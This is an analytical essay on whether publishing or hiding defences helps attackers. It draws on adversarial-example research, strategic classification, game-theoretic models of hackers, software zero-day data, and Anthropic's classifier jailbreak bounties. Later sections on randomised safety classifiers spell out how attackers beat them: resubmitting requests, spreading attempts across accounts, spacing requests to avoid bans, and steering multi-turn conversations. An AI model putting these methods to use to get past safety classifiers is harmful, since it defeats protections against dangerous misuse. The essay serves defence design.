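An attacker who has read a defence's code knows far more than one who knows only that the defence exists. Many defences against adversarial examples looked strong until somebody who understood them tried to break them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) summarises three rounds of such tests. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) also report how often designers had tried attacks tailored to their own defences.

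| Year | What independent testers examined | What they found | Share of defences whose designers had tried adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Ten methods for detecting adversarial examples | Adaptive attackers could evade all ten | Close to zero |
| 2018 | Nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference | Seven relied on a flaw that adaptive attackers could get round | One third |
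| 2020 | Thirteen defences from leading conferences | Testers got round all thirteen | Nearly all |

The flaw that testers found in 2018 shows how a defence can look stronger than it is. Attackers usually find adversarial examples by calculating how slight changes to each pixel would affect the classifier's output. The seven defences disrupted this calculation, so standard attacks failed, but the pictures that would fool the classifier still existed. Attackers who understood the flaw could find them by other means.

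By 2020 most designers were testing their defences against adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues still got round all thirteen defences they studied. For each defence, they read the paper and code, worked out why the designers' tests might have missed something, and built an attack for it. Their attacks were consistently simpler than those the designers had tried. The designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it enough to the new one. When contacted, every team of designers acknowledged that the attacks worked, except one that did not reply.

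This record doesn't isolate the effect of disclosure. The designers knew their defences best and still failed to break them. The outside testers had different skills and, unlike the designers, no reason to hope the defences would hold. Reading about a defence therefore helps mainly those who can use the knowledge. A company that gives its own staff full information about a defence may still miss flaws that a determined outsider would find.

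Tramèr and colleagues also concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and need careful adjustment to each defence. That may be out of date, because OpenAI's automated attackers adapted to Astra's answers, although adapting to answers is not the same as working out a weakness from code.

#### The rule for testing defences

Researchers responded by tightening the rules for tests. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of how the defence works. If the designers then change the defence, testers have to start again with knowledge of the new version.

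Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) turned this into general guidance in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. Following Kerckhoffs's principle, they advise testers to assume that the attacker knows everything about the defence. They allow the defender to keep a small, easily replaced secret, like a cipher's key, but only if attackers cannot extract it by sending requests to the system.

Fresh randomness for each input meets both conditions, provided we assume the attacker knows the odds. A fixed random number added to every output does not, because an attacker can work it out by comparing an output with what it should have been. A safety classifier's threshold also fails, because users can narrow it down by seeing which answers get through.

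In their guidance, Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying attackers who are unaware of the defence. An earlier paper by two researchers, one of whom helped write the guidance, included such attackers only to show that some defences failed even against them. Both researchers now regret not making this clear and ask others not to cite the paper to justify testing against such attackers.

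The rule makes sense for judging whether a defence is sound, but it also explains why there are so few figures on what secrecy is worth. Tests with full knowledge have become the most common kind in research on adversarial examples, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025). If every attacker has full knowledge, a test cannot show how much that knowledge helped. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) instead tested nine defences against adaptive attackers of varying strength who could not see inside the model, to find out whether defences that fail against a fully informed attacker might still work against a weaker one.

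Some defences have survived informed testing, but they have drawbacks. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* names adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist adversarial examples by training it on them. This lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, becomes harder with larger models and does not carry over to kinds of attack left out of the training. Other defences come with a mathematical guarantee, but they need much more computing power, and the guarantee usually covers only very small changes to the image.

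The surviving defences remain useful after publication. RobustBench, the public collection that supplied Fenaux and colleagues' hardened models, lets anyone download the models and ranks them by how well they resist an attacker who has their parameters.

### What tests of language models leave out

Testers who adapt to the safeguards of language models have also broken defences that earlier tests had not, though this often took a long time. Published results on Anthropic's classifiers do not show how much of this success came from knowing the defence. The experts who succeeded where the bounty participants failed may have known more about the system, but they also had automated tools. OpenAI's two tests of Astra did not compare informed attackers with uninformed ones either.

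A developer could run the missing comparison by randomly assigning testers to groups that get different amounts of information about the same classifier. One group might get only the public description, another the rules and a third the parameters.

The gain is hard to measure mainly because full success is rare. In Anthropic's public test, only about 1.2% of participants got through every question. If more information doubled this rate, a developer comparing testers with and without the extra information would need roughly 2,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. Recording how long each tester takes to get a first partial answer would need fewer people, because many more would produce a result. It would also show how much effort the information saves attackers.

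### When hiding a rule hurts the side that hides it

People other than attackers also respond to what they know about a rule. In strategic classification, a branch of machine-learning theory, an organisation such as a bank uses a classifier to make decisions about applicants, who may change their applications to get a better result. Researchers usually assume that applicants know the rule exactly. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) asked what happens when the bank hides it.

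For example, a bank wants to lend to people with a credit score of 600 or more. Anyone can raise their score by up to 50 points through tricks that do not make them more likely to repay, such as opening extra credit cards. If the bank publishes its cut-off, it should choose 650. Applicants with scores from 600 to 649 will raise them to 650, and nobody below 600 can reach it, so the bank will lend to exactly the people it wants to.

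The bank then hides the cut-off but keeps it at 650. Applicants estimate it from their friends' results and raise their scores only as far as they think necessary.

| What applicants think the cut-off is | What creditworthy applicants with 600 to 649 do | What the bank does |
|---|---|---|
| 650 | Raise their scores to 650 | Approves all of them |
| 640 | Raise their scores to 640, or do nothing if they already have that | Refuses all of them |
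| 660 | Raise their scores to 660 if they have at least 610, and otherwise give up | Approves those with 610 or more and refuses the rest |

If applicants' estimate of the cut-off is only ten points too low, the bank turns away every creditworthy applicant in this range. Applicants could aim higher, but in the model extra effort reduces their payoff, and those near 600 have no room to do so. The bank could lower its hidden cut-off to compensate, but it would need to know what applicants believe. Ghalme and colleagues point out that a bank that hides its rule from applicants does not know how they will respond.

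Ghalme and colleagues call the increase in the bank's errors from hiding its rule the price of opacity. They prove that it must be positive if the share of people for whom hiding the rule changes the bank's decision is more than twice the published rule's error rate. They show that the bank would approve all of these people under the published rule and refuse all of them under the hidden one. Some may be people the bank ought to refuse, but the published rule gets every one of those wrong, so their share of the population cannot exceed its error rate. The price of opacity is therefore at least the share of people affected minus twice that error rate. If hiding the rule changes the decision for 12% of people and the published rule is wrong for 4%, hiding it adds at least 4 percentage points to the bank's errors.

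Ghalme and colleagues tested this on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an online service where people lend to one another. They simulated how applicants would change their applications after seeing a limited number of other people's results. When applicants saw few results, the hidden rule's error rate was about 9 percentage points higher than the published rule's. When they saw 4,096, the gap was still about 4 points. The hidden rule turned down roughly half of the creditworthy applicants who had little information and would have been approved under the published rule.

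Prosper's data included a social network, which let the researchers simulate what each person would learn from friends and friends of friends. One applicant would have got a loan on her original application. But the bank had refused all but one of the people she could learn from, so she misjudged the rule, changed her application and was turned down. People with few connections suffered most. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) describes related work on what happens when groups differ in how much they can learn about a rule from their peers.

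These results assume the bank designs its rule for applicants who know it, then hides the rule. The price of opacity can also be negative, because applicants who misjudge the rule sometimes fail to exploit its mistakes. In one of Ghalme and colleagues' simulated populations, hiding the rule reduced errors however many results applicants saw.

A bank that keeps changing its rule has a further problem, because applicants may respond to old versions. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, modelled applicants who know only past rules and give less weight to older ones, multiplying the weight by a number γ between 0 and 1 for each step back in time. They proved that in the worst case hiding the current rule can multiply the bank's mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9. In other cases, the multiplier is the number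 of different kinds of applicant who can make themselves look the same. These results are for the hardest possible sequence of applicants, so the increase might be much smaller for a typical bank.

#### Revealing part of the rule

*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) showed that an organisation sometimes does better by publishing part of its rule than by publishing all of it. In one of the paper's examples, two thirds of applicants are qualified, and an unqualified applicant can pass for a qualified one at a cost of 0.75. If acceptance is worth 1 and the company publishes its whole rule, unqualified applicants gain 0.25 by disguising themselves, so the company accepts everyone and is wrong about a third of them.

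Now suppose the company says only that it uses one of two rules. Applicants think the two equally likely, and a disguise would work under only one of them. Unqualified applicants would pay 0.75 for a half chance of acceptance, so they don't disguise themselves, and the company judges everyone correctly.

Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, studied organisations that publish a list of possible rules without saying how likely each one is. A firm might say that its job interviews will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms, but not which. Strong candidates are ready for both, while weaker ones may find that too much work. In a simulation, the classifier was right 88.4% of the time when people knew the rule, 94.5% when they knew it was one of two possible rules, and 99.2% when it was one of three. Hikri and Rosenfeld found that accuracy was usually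 highest somewhere between full disclosure and none.

Their model assumes that people make an effort only if it guarantees success under every rule on the list. This may be reasonable for a job candidate who could waste weeks of preparation. An attacker who can send an AI system another request for almost nothing has little reason to be so cautious, and can try an approach that works under only one of the rules.

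#### Honest users and attackers

*Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) explains why theorists have reached different conclusions about secrecy. A decision-maker who randomises against a pure adversary does better to hide the outcome of the random draw. But people seeking a favourable decision are not pure adversaries, because the decision-maker wants some of them to succeed. Openness makes their behaviour easier to predict and influence.

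The bank loses by hiding its rule when many of the people who respond to it are creditworthy, when they need to know the rule to get through, and when the bank has set its cut-off on the assumption that they know it. A safety classifier faces both honest users and attackers. The developer wants a chemistry student with a harmless question to get an answer, so hiding the rules can hurt them both. Like the borrower who spoiled a good application, the student may guess wrongly at the rule and reword the question into one that the classifier blocks. But the developer wants a would-be poisoner to fail, so their interests are almost exactly opposed.

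## Whether openness brings in more fixers than attackers

Measuring what each attacker gains from a disclosure leaves out the people who read it in order to help. If openness attracts enough of them, they may report a flaw before any attacker finds it, and the defence may end up stronger even though every attacker knows more about it. Bellovin and Bush made this claim about software in 2002, but they based it on experience and examples.

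### Who bothers to examine a closed system

Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, proved a formal version of the claim. Sunoo Park also co-wrote the paper on security by transparency with Hall and Mundahl. In Park and Park's model, hackers choose which system to search for flaws. Good hackers report the flaws they find, and bad ones exploit or sell them. The outcome depends on which kind of hacker finds a flaw first.

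Drawing on interviews with hackers, Park and Park report that good and bad hackers are equally skilled on average but gain different amounts from finding a flaw. A bad hacker can earn a lot from extortion or a sale, while a good one gets some professional credit and perhaps a bounty. One hacker who now prefers to report flaws said that ten or fifteen years ago they would have taken every dollar on offer.

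Hackers can examine an open system freely, but to examine a closed one they have to work out how it operates or risk being sued. Openness here includes documentation, promises not to sue researchers, and payments for reported flaws.

In a small example, two equally skilled hackers choose between an open system and a closed one, each with one flaw. Each hacker has a 20% chance of being bad, and neither knows whether the other is bad. A flaw is worth 10 to a bad hacker and 4 to a good one, and examining the closed system costs 2. A hacker alone on a system finds its flaw. If both choose the same system, each has a 50% chance of finding the flaw first.

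Suppose each hacker expects the other to choose the closed system if bad and the open one if good.

| | Chance of finding the flaw first | Net gain to a bad hacker | Net gain to a good hacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Open system** | 60% | 6 | 2.4 |
| **Closed system** | 90% | 7 | 1.6 |

The closed system offers a better chance because fewer hackers choose it. The extra 30 percentage points are worth 3 to a bad hacker, more than the cost of 2, but only 1.2 to a good one. Bad hackers therefore choose the closed system and good hackers choose the open one. These are the choices each hacker expected the others to make, so this is a Nash equilibrium, in which only bad hackers find the flaw in the closed system.

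Park and Park prove a version of this for two hackers whose skills vary. They show that whoever finds a flaw in the closed system is more likely to be bad than whoever finds one in the open system, provided the flaw is worth at least twice as much to a bad hacker as it costs to examine the closed system. The factor of two arises because, if both hackers choose the open system, each gets about half the reward on average. A bad hacker will therefore switch to the closed system only if the full reward minus the cost exceeds half the reward.

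The separation is rarely as clean as in the example, because motives vary within each group. In one of the settings Park and Park use for their estimates, 20% of hackers are bad, and the average reward is 2 for a bad hacker and 1 for a good one. If only hackers with a reward above 2 try to hack the closed system, about 40% of those who try are bad. If the threshold is 4, about 65% are. Bad hackers are always over-represented among those who try, but they are not always a majority.

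The main theorem covers any number of systems, each with its own value and cost, and an uncertain number of hackers. In its first part, bad hackers get more than their share of the value found in closed systems and less than their share of the value found in open ones. This holds for any number of hackers, as long as some of them examine a closed system.

The second part is stronger and needs two more conditions. There must be enough hackers, and very large rewards must be more common among bad hackers than good ones by at least some fixed factor. A good hacker is then more likely to find the flaw first in any open system than in any closed one, and the reverse holds for bad hackers. Park and Park expect much the same if hackers can examine as many systems as they like. Everyone would then examine all the open systems, so bad hackers would find flaws first there in exact proportion to their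 share of all hackers. In closed systems, they would still come first more often than that.

### How many hackers it takes

The theorem requires many hackers because there may be nobody looking for flaws in a closed system. A flaw that nobody looks for does no harm, and secrecy is meant to keep people from looking.

Park and Park calculated how many hackers would be enough, assuming that 20% are bad. They had ChatGPT compute the figures and checked each one with a separate program. In most of the settings they tried, fewer than 60 hackers are enough. The number rises to 4,303 when the closed system is expensive to examine, skill varies widely, and good hackers are almost as well rewarded as bad ones. They call all these figures conservative.

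The table uses their rewards, with averages of 2 and 1, but assumes that all hackers are equally skilled. It gives the chance that a bad hacker finds a system's flaw first. The open system's figures depend slightly on the cost of examining the closed one, so some are ranges.

| Average number of hackers | Open system | Closed system that costs 1 to examine | Closed system that costs 5 to examine |
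|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16–19% | 33% | 10% |
| 100 | 18–20% | 65% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 89% | 76% |

With ten hackers, the closed system that costs 5 to examine is safer than the open one, because usually nobody examines it, but with 100 hackers it is more than twice as dangerous. Park and Park consider only lower costs, since they think people would rarely examine a system with a cost of 5, whereas the long record of research on closed products suggests that people do examine them. Secrecy can therefore protect an obscure system with few attackers, much as Swire's first-time attack suggests, but far more than ten people probe a public AI service.

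### When looking is not free

Examining a real system takes time even if its owner publishes everything. Park and Park say that their results do not immediately carry over if every hacker has to spend even a little effort examining an open system. As the number of hackers grows, each one's chance of being first falls, and eventually only those with very large rewards find the effort worthwhile. Most of them are bad, so the mix of hackers becomes the same in open and closed systems.

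In the example from the table, suppose the open system costs 0.1 to examine and the closed one costs 1. The chance that a bad hacker finds the open system's flaw first is then 19% with ten hackers, 32% with 100 and 59% with 1,000. The closed system's figures stay at 33%, 65% and 89%. The open system is still safer at each of these sizes, as Park and Park expect for realistic numbers of hackers. But its risk no longer stays near 20%, and its advantage disappears as the number of hackers grows further.

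The original results hold if examining open systems takes no effort for some good hackers, however few. Park and Park think this is realistic because people often find flaws by accident. Users of an AI system find flaws this way when they notice that a classifier has let through something it should have blocked. But they can notice this whether or not the developer has published anything, so accidental discovery is only a partial argument for publishing a classifier's design.

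A bounty can offset the cost of examining a system. It can even reverse the result, because the outcome in the model depends on which hackers gain more from a flaw, whatever their intentions. If a flaw were usually worth more to good hackers than to bad ones, good hackers would be the ones willing to pay to examine the system.

### A reported flaw is not a repaired one

Park and Park count a system as safe as soon as a good hacker finds the flaw first, although the owner still has to repair it before an attacker finds it too.

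Slow repairs shrink the open system's safety advantage but don't eliminate it. With 100 hackers, a free open system and a closed one that costs 1, the chance of an attack rises from 18% to 59% for the open system and from 65% to 81% for the closed one if attackers exploit half of all reported flaws before anyone repairs them. The closed system is safer only if its owner repairs flaws much faster. If that owner repaired every reported flaw in time, the open system would be more dangerous once attackers exploited more than about 57% of the flaws reported in it.

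This could happen if reports about open systems tend to become public while reports about closed ones stay private. A company with paid staff may also repair its product sooner than volunteers repair theirs. We cannot tell from the model which of these is typical.

### Anderson's case that openness helps both sides equally

Twenty-four years earlier, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson had argued instead, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, that under quite reasonable assumptions, making flaws easier or harder to find helps attackers and defenders equally.

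Anderson started from the observation that software testers find the most obvious faults first, so each further improvement takes longer. After *t* hours of testing and repair, the chance that the next hour of use reveals another fault is about *K*/*t*, where *K* depends on how good the program was to begin with. A program that has to run for 10,000 hours between failures therefore needs roughly 10,000 hours of testing.

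Suppose the program is closed and every fault takes five times as long to find. In 10,000 hours, the testers achieve what they would have achieved in 2,000 hours on an open program, so they leave behind faults that someone with full access could find in about 2,000 hours. The attacker also takes five times as long, which cancels the effect of the slower testing, so the attack again takes about 10,000 hours.

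Many readers took this to mean that open systems are no better than closed ones in practice. A later chapter by Anderson, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, corrects this reading by comparing the result with a theorem about auctions. The theorem holds that every well-behaved type of auction raises the same amount of money on average. Small differences in the rules have cost governments fortunes in practice, and the theorem is useful because it identifies the conditions that matter. Anderson's result assumes that a program has many independent faults, that people find them at random, and that the owner repairs each one immediately.

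Anderson's ideal case also assumes a fixed set of testers. Park and Park's hackers move between systems in response to openness, which changes who works on each system as well as how fast they work. Their result is therefore compatible with Anderson's, and can be read as one way in which the real world departs from his ideal case.

Anderson discussed several other departures, and they do not all favour openness.

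A system with a very large number of rare faults favours attackers, whether it is open or closed. Anderson imagines a program with a million faults, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs only one, and can expect to find it in about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours will find about 1,000 faults, so the chance that the attacker's fault is among them is about one in a thousand. Jailbreaks may be like this, since people can word a request in countless ways. But a developer who learns of one jailbreak may be able to repair a classifier so that it also blocks many others that work for the same reason.

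Faults with a common cause can also make a system that has been obscure for years fail quickly. Banks protected cash-machine PINs for about twenty years with special processors that few people outside the industry had studied. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, they soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

Anderson thought that companies may do little about flaws without the threat of eventual publication. His team once gave a manufacturer nine months' warning of a flaw, and the company spent all of it arguing about which department was to blame. According to an earlier study, IBM repaired faults in its mainframe software the eighth time customers reported them.

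For evidence on open systems, Anderson compared Windows with GNU/Linux, whose program code anyone can read. Both had about fifty reported security flaws a year. Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users, so on his theory it should have been 10 to 20 times as reliable. He inferred that better code or more effective testing was helping GNU/Linux make up the difference. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the number of reported flaws also depends on how many people look for them.

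Developers of AI systems can avoid Anderson's symmetry, because their staff can test a classifier with full access while attackers can only send it requests. In his equations, this slows the attacker but not the defender. He doubted that software companies could keep such an advantage for long, because tens of thousands of outsiders soon test a product far more than a few dozen employees do. The same may be true of a chat service with millions of users, unless automated testing lets the developer keep up.

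### What happened to software flaws after publication

Software offers the best data on what attackers do before and after a flaw becomes public. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) studied zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws that nobody has yet disclosed. They worked at the anti-virus company Symantec and searched its records from 11 million computers for malicious files that had appeared before the flaws they exploited were disclosed.

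One study found 18 flaws, disclosed between 2008 and 2011, that attackers had exploited before disclosure. Nobody had previously linked 11 of them to zero-day attacks. The attacks went on for 312 days on average before disclosure, and one lasted 30 months. This supports Bellovin and Bush's claim that attackers can know about a flaw long before most defenders do.

However, the secret attacks were mostly small. For 15 of the 18 flaws, they reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. After publication, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000.

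Part of this rise may come from the way Bilge and Dumitras counted. Before publication they counted downloads of malicious files, and afterwards detections by anti-virus software, which usually learns to recognise an attack only once someone has published the flaw. The records also cover only Symantec's customers and leave out attacks through websites. Even so, the number of different malicious files exploiting the flaws rose at least 183-fold, and Bilge and Dumitras doubt that criminals repackaging old files could alone explain such large increases. After publication, then, many more people face an attack, but they can defend against it if they act in time, whereas the few earlier victims could not detect it.

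Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, whose finding that attacks decline after publication was discussed earlier, took more even-handed measurements. They used 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate users, so any attempt to break in counts as an attack. They checked the incoming traffic for attempts to exploit any of 328 flaws, over nine weeks between November 2002 and December 2003.

The decline follows an initial jump in attacks. Publishing a flaw without a repair added about 0.74 attacks a day on each computer, compared with keeping it secret. Releasing a repair for a published flaw then removed about 0.48. But releasing a repair for a flaw that had been secret added about 0.25, apparently because attackers could work out the flaw from the repair. The first attack came an average of 16 days after publication when a repair was published with the flaw, and 40 days after when it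 wasn't. The sizes of these effects are uncertain, because only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks and one of the study's statistical models suggests that repairs for published flaws increase attacks.

How much a publisher reveals also matters. In the study that compared full with limited publication, full publication did not change the total number of attacks but let them reach a larger share of the systems they targeted, according to a Temple University course summary. The same number of attacks can therefore do more damage when they come before users have installed repairs.

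Users are often slow to install repairs. Bilge and Dumitras cite research on flaws published between 2000 and 2007, 43% of which had a repair on the day of publication. Another study found that a typical Windows user had to manage 14 separate update systems. Some delay is reasonable, since more than one repair in ten may contain faults of its own.

#### Faster attackers in 2026

AI tools have probably shortened the time available for repairs. Park and Park write that these tools find flaws far more efficiently than before and let more people look for them. Human developers still have to sort through the reports, check difficult cases and release repairs that do not break anything else, so unrepaired flaws are piling up. Anil Madhavapeddy, whom they cite, claimed in the title of an August 2026 post that a rumour of a bug is now enough to find an exploit.

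If that is right, even a vague warning may give too much away. A company that announces a flaw in its file-upload feature but withholds the details until customers have installed the repair is assuming that attackers will need weeks to work them out. Data from the decoy computers suggest that attackers usually did need that long in 2003. An attacker with an AI system that can study the program may need much less time, while customers install repairs no faster than before.

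Park and Park think these changes would strengthen their theorem. Good hackers may lose interest if nobody repairs the flaws they report, and bad ones may profit more if AI makes it easier to turn a flaw into an attack. But they don't discuss how AI changes how hard it is to examine closed systems. If a tool can quickly work out how a closed product operates, the product becomes more like an open one. Its secrecy protects it less, but it also loses some of its special attraction for bad hackers.

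### Harms that nobody can patch

The data on software may be a poor guide to AI for another reason. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argued that AI researchers had borrowed their ideas about publication from computer security, where disclosing flaws often favours defenders, and warned against assuming the same of AI research. Whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more depends partly on whether an adequate defence is possible and whether attackers would have made the discovery themselves.

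A software flaw can usually be repaired, and once users install the fix, attackers can no longer use what they learned. Some misuse of AI can't be fixed this way. If somebody publishes a method for imitating a person's voice from a short recording, no update will enable people to recognise an imitation of a relative over the telephone. Publication may still prompt banks to stop accepting voices as proof of identity, but that takes years and protects only the banks' customers.

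Safety classifiers on a developer's own servers are easier to fix than voices or ordinary software because users don't have to install the fix. Publishing a weakness therefore does limited damage if the developer already has a fix or can make one quickly.

Central control has limits, though. A developer that has released a model and its safeguards for download cannot update the copies. A repair can also come too late, because a person who has already obtained dangerous instructions keeps them. And some weaknesses may be impractical to repair, for instance if the only way to stop an attack is to refuse many innocent requests that resemble it. For a hosted classifier, the damage from a weakness depends on how long attackers can use it before the developer fixes it, and on what they can obtain in that time.

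Shevlane and Dafoe's other factor is independent discovery. Secrecy is less valuable if outsiders would find the weakness anyway. The 18 zero-day flaws show that attackers find flaws on their own, though the small number of victims suggests few attackers knew about each one.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Constitutional Classifiers are the main case in which an AI company has publicly described its defence and invited outsiders to break it. Anthropic first ran a private bounty through HackerOne, a company that organises such programmes. Sharma and colleagues then published the method with the bounty's results, and a public demonstration followed in February 2025.

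| | Invited bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| People taking part | 183 active, out of 405 invited | 339 |
| Estimated hours of work | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Average hours per person | 26 | 11 |
| Questions a universal jailbreak had to get answered | 10 | 8 |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Four people got through every question, one of them with a universal jailbreak |
| Money | Up to $15,000 offered | $55,000 paid |

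The figure for hours spent on the bounty is a rough estimate. Sharma and colleagues paid testers $50 each time they answered a survey about their work, and stressed that the payment did not depend on the hours reported. They spent almost $3,000 on this, or just under 60 answers, and estimated the rest. Their 90% confidence interval is 3,242 to 7,417 hours, so they claim only "more than 3,000".

The timing of the jailbreak is weak evidence that publishing the method led to it, even though none appeared before publication and one appeared within days of it. The bounty testers already knew the architecture, and the later crowd was almost twice as large. The bounty also tested the early version, which refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A system that refuses so much is harder to break and would be unacceptable to most customers, so we can infer little from its clean record about a version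 that people could use.

The demonstration was a cheap way for Anthropic to find faults and learn which broad strategies worked. It paid $55,000, about $15 for each hour that participants spent, and only to people who succeeded.

Anthropic then moved to the newer design, which can judge both sides of a conversation together. Cunningham and colleagues tested it in much the same way. They gave testers access to the guarded model and eight target questions, and counted an answer as a success if it scored at least half as high as an unguarded model's answer would.

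Testers of the newest classifiers made 198,000 attempts in 1,700 hours, nearly 120 an hour, which suggests heavy use of automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues counted only attempts by users whom the classifier had refused more than 5% of the time, to exclude people using the programme for other purposes. This is reasonable, but the total then depends on how well the classifier identified its own attackers. The one high-risk vulnerability that the testers found is more useful than the total, since the developer could act on it.

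This evidence does not show that openness attracted more fixers than attackers. The programmes recorded the people who took part, but Anthropic has no comparable record of people who found a weakness and kept quiet. A fair test would also need a similar classifier whose developer had published nothing about it, and no company has run that comparison.

The case does show that a developer can separate things that Park and Park combine under openness. A published description makes a system easier for everyone to study, including attackers. Giving invited, vetted testers information and a reward helps only people who are likely to report what they find. In Park and Park's model, this should be safer than full openness, because bad hackers still have to spend effort examining the system. The weakness is that the developer has to choose the right people. Anthropic turned away about half of its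 800 applicants, and some of them may have been better at breaking classifiers than those it accepted.

Rewards affect who looks for flaws as much as access does. Bilge and Dumitras reported that in 2012 an unpublished software flaw could sell for up to $250,000, while companies that bought flaws to build protections paid up to $10,000. That gap gives malicious hackers far more reason than good-faith ones to put effort into a closed product. Nobody has published comparable prices for jailbreaks of AI systems. If few buyers will pay much for one, a bounty of $15,000 or $50,000 may be the best offer most finders will get, and good-faith finders would then have the stronger reason to study even a closed classifier. A bounty won't tempt someone who wants the jailbreak to make a weapon, so it can only pay someone else to find the same weakness first.

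## Whether randomisation works for AI safety classifiers

Anyone who knows of a weakness in a fixed classifier can exploit it until the developer repairs it. A developer could instead pick among several defences at random, so that an attack that worked a minute ago may fail now. The developer could also publish the odds, as the warehouse owner did. Whether this helps depends largely on how often an attacker can try again.

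### What a developer could randomise

| What varies | What the developer can publish | The draw |
|---|---|---|
| Decision threshold | The possible thresholds and the odds of each | The threshold for this request |
| Choice of classifier | The list of classifiers and how often each one runs | The classifier that checks this request |
| Hidden marker in the system's instructions | That a marker exists and what happens if it turns up in an answer | The marker in this conversation |
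| Human review | The share of conversations that staff read | Which conversations they read |

A hidden marker is a random string that the developer adds to the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. If the string appears in an answer, the model has probably leaked its instructions, and software can block the answer. A string of 20 random letters has about 2 × 10^28 possible values, so an attacker is very unlikely to guess it, and the developer can use a new one for every conversation without honest users noticing. Of the four, the marker is the most like a cipher's key. But it catches only attacks that make the model output the string, and a model can give dangerous chemistry advice without revealing its instructions.

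Developers can also hide how they process requests. The AlcaTRAz defence rewrites each prompt according to a rule before the model sees it. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) considers an attacker who knows that the defence is running but not which rule it uses.

Hiding which rule a defence uses helps little if there are only a few to choose from. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that attackers can often work out how a detector prepares its input, because there are few common methods. It proposes encrypting the data with a secret key before the detector reads it. The defender can then choose at random from far more possibilities, although the key stays the same until somebody changes it.

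### Trying again

Suppose a developer picks a classifier at random for each request, and a particular harmful request gets past the chosen classifier 5% of the time. An attacker who sends it once will probably fail. If he sends it 20 times without changing it, the chance that it gets through at least once is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. With 60 tries the chance is 95%.

An attacker can keep submitting the same input to a randomised classifier until it makes a mistake. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this the Nag Factor in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, after research on children who keep asking for something until their parents give in. If the classifier is right with probability *p* on each independent draw, it is right on all *N* draws with probability *p*^*N*. A deterministic classifier always gives the same answer to the same input,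 so resubmitting it doesn't help the attacker.

One experiment tested this on CIFAR-10 images with randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the majority answer. One version used new noise each time, and the other always used the same noise. As the attacker made more attempts, the version with new noise became less accurate than the fixed one, even with 100 copies of each image.

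A developer can avoid the problem by fixing the draw for each account. The request then gets through on 5% of accounts, however often it is repeated, and an attacker needs 20 accounts for a 64% chance that at least one lets it through. But fixing the draw stops only exact repetition, because a reworded request gives the classifier a new input to score. If the classifier checks answers, its input can change even when the request doesn't, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and so may answer the same question differently each time.

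A fixed draw also gives the attacker time to find out which classifier is in use. If one classifier blocks a certain harmless question and another allows it, the attacker can tell them apart by asking it once. Once the attacker knows the draw, randomising is no better than the best fixed arrangement. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) shows the same for monitoring a computer network. The developer therefore has to choose between fresh draws, which help attackers who keep retrying, and fixed draws, which help attackers who first test which classifier they face.

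#### What bans change

Banning accounts limits the number of tries. The table assumes that each fresh draw has a 5% chance of letting the harmful request through and that the developer bans an account after a set number of blocked requests. For comparison, it includes an honest user who sends 1,000 requests a year, of which the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% on average.

| Blocked requests before a ban | Chance that one account gets the request through | Accounts needed for a 95% chance | Chance that the honest user is banned within a year |
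|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 59 | 98% |
| 3 | 14% | 20 | 76% |
| 10 | 40% | 6 | 0.8% |
| No limit | Practically 100% | 1 | 0% |

A limit strict enough to make the attacker collect dozens of accounts would also ban almost every regular customer. The developer can do better by counting only recent blocks, which would ban an attacker blocked twenty times in an hour but not an honest user blocked four times a year. An attacker can respond by spacing out his requests, but that at least slows him down.

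A patrol doesn't have this difficulty. A hijacker with a 5% chance of getting past the air marshals has a 95% chance of being killed or imprisoned, in which case his organisation also loses a trained member and perhaps the element of surprise. Someone who gets a refusal from a chat service loses only a few seconds and possibly an email address.

An attacker also learns during a conversation. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) models jailbreaking as a game over several turns, in which the attacker sees each of the defender's moves before responding. A reply that seems safe by itself, such as steering the conversation to a related subject, may help the attacker later. A classifier that makes a new random draw at every turn would also give the attacker several tries within one conversation.

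### Whether a mixture can beat its best member

The retry problem concerns attackers with many tries, but theorists have mostly studied whether picking classifiers at random helps against an attacker who has only one.

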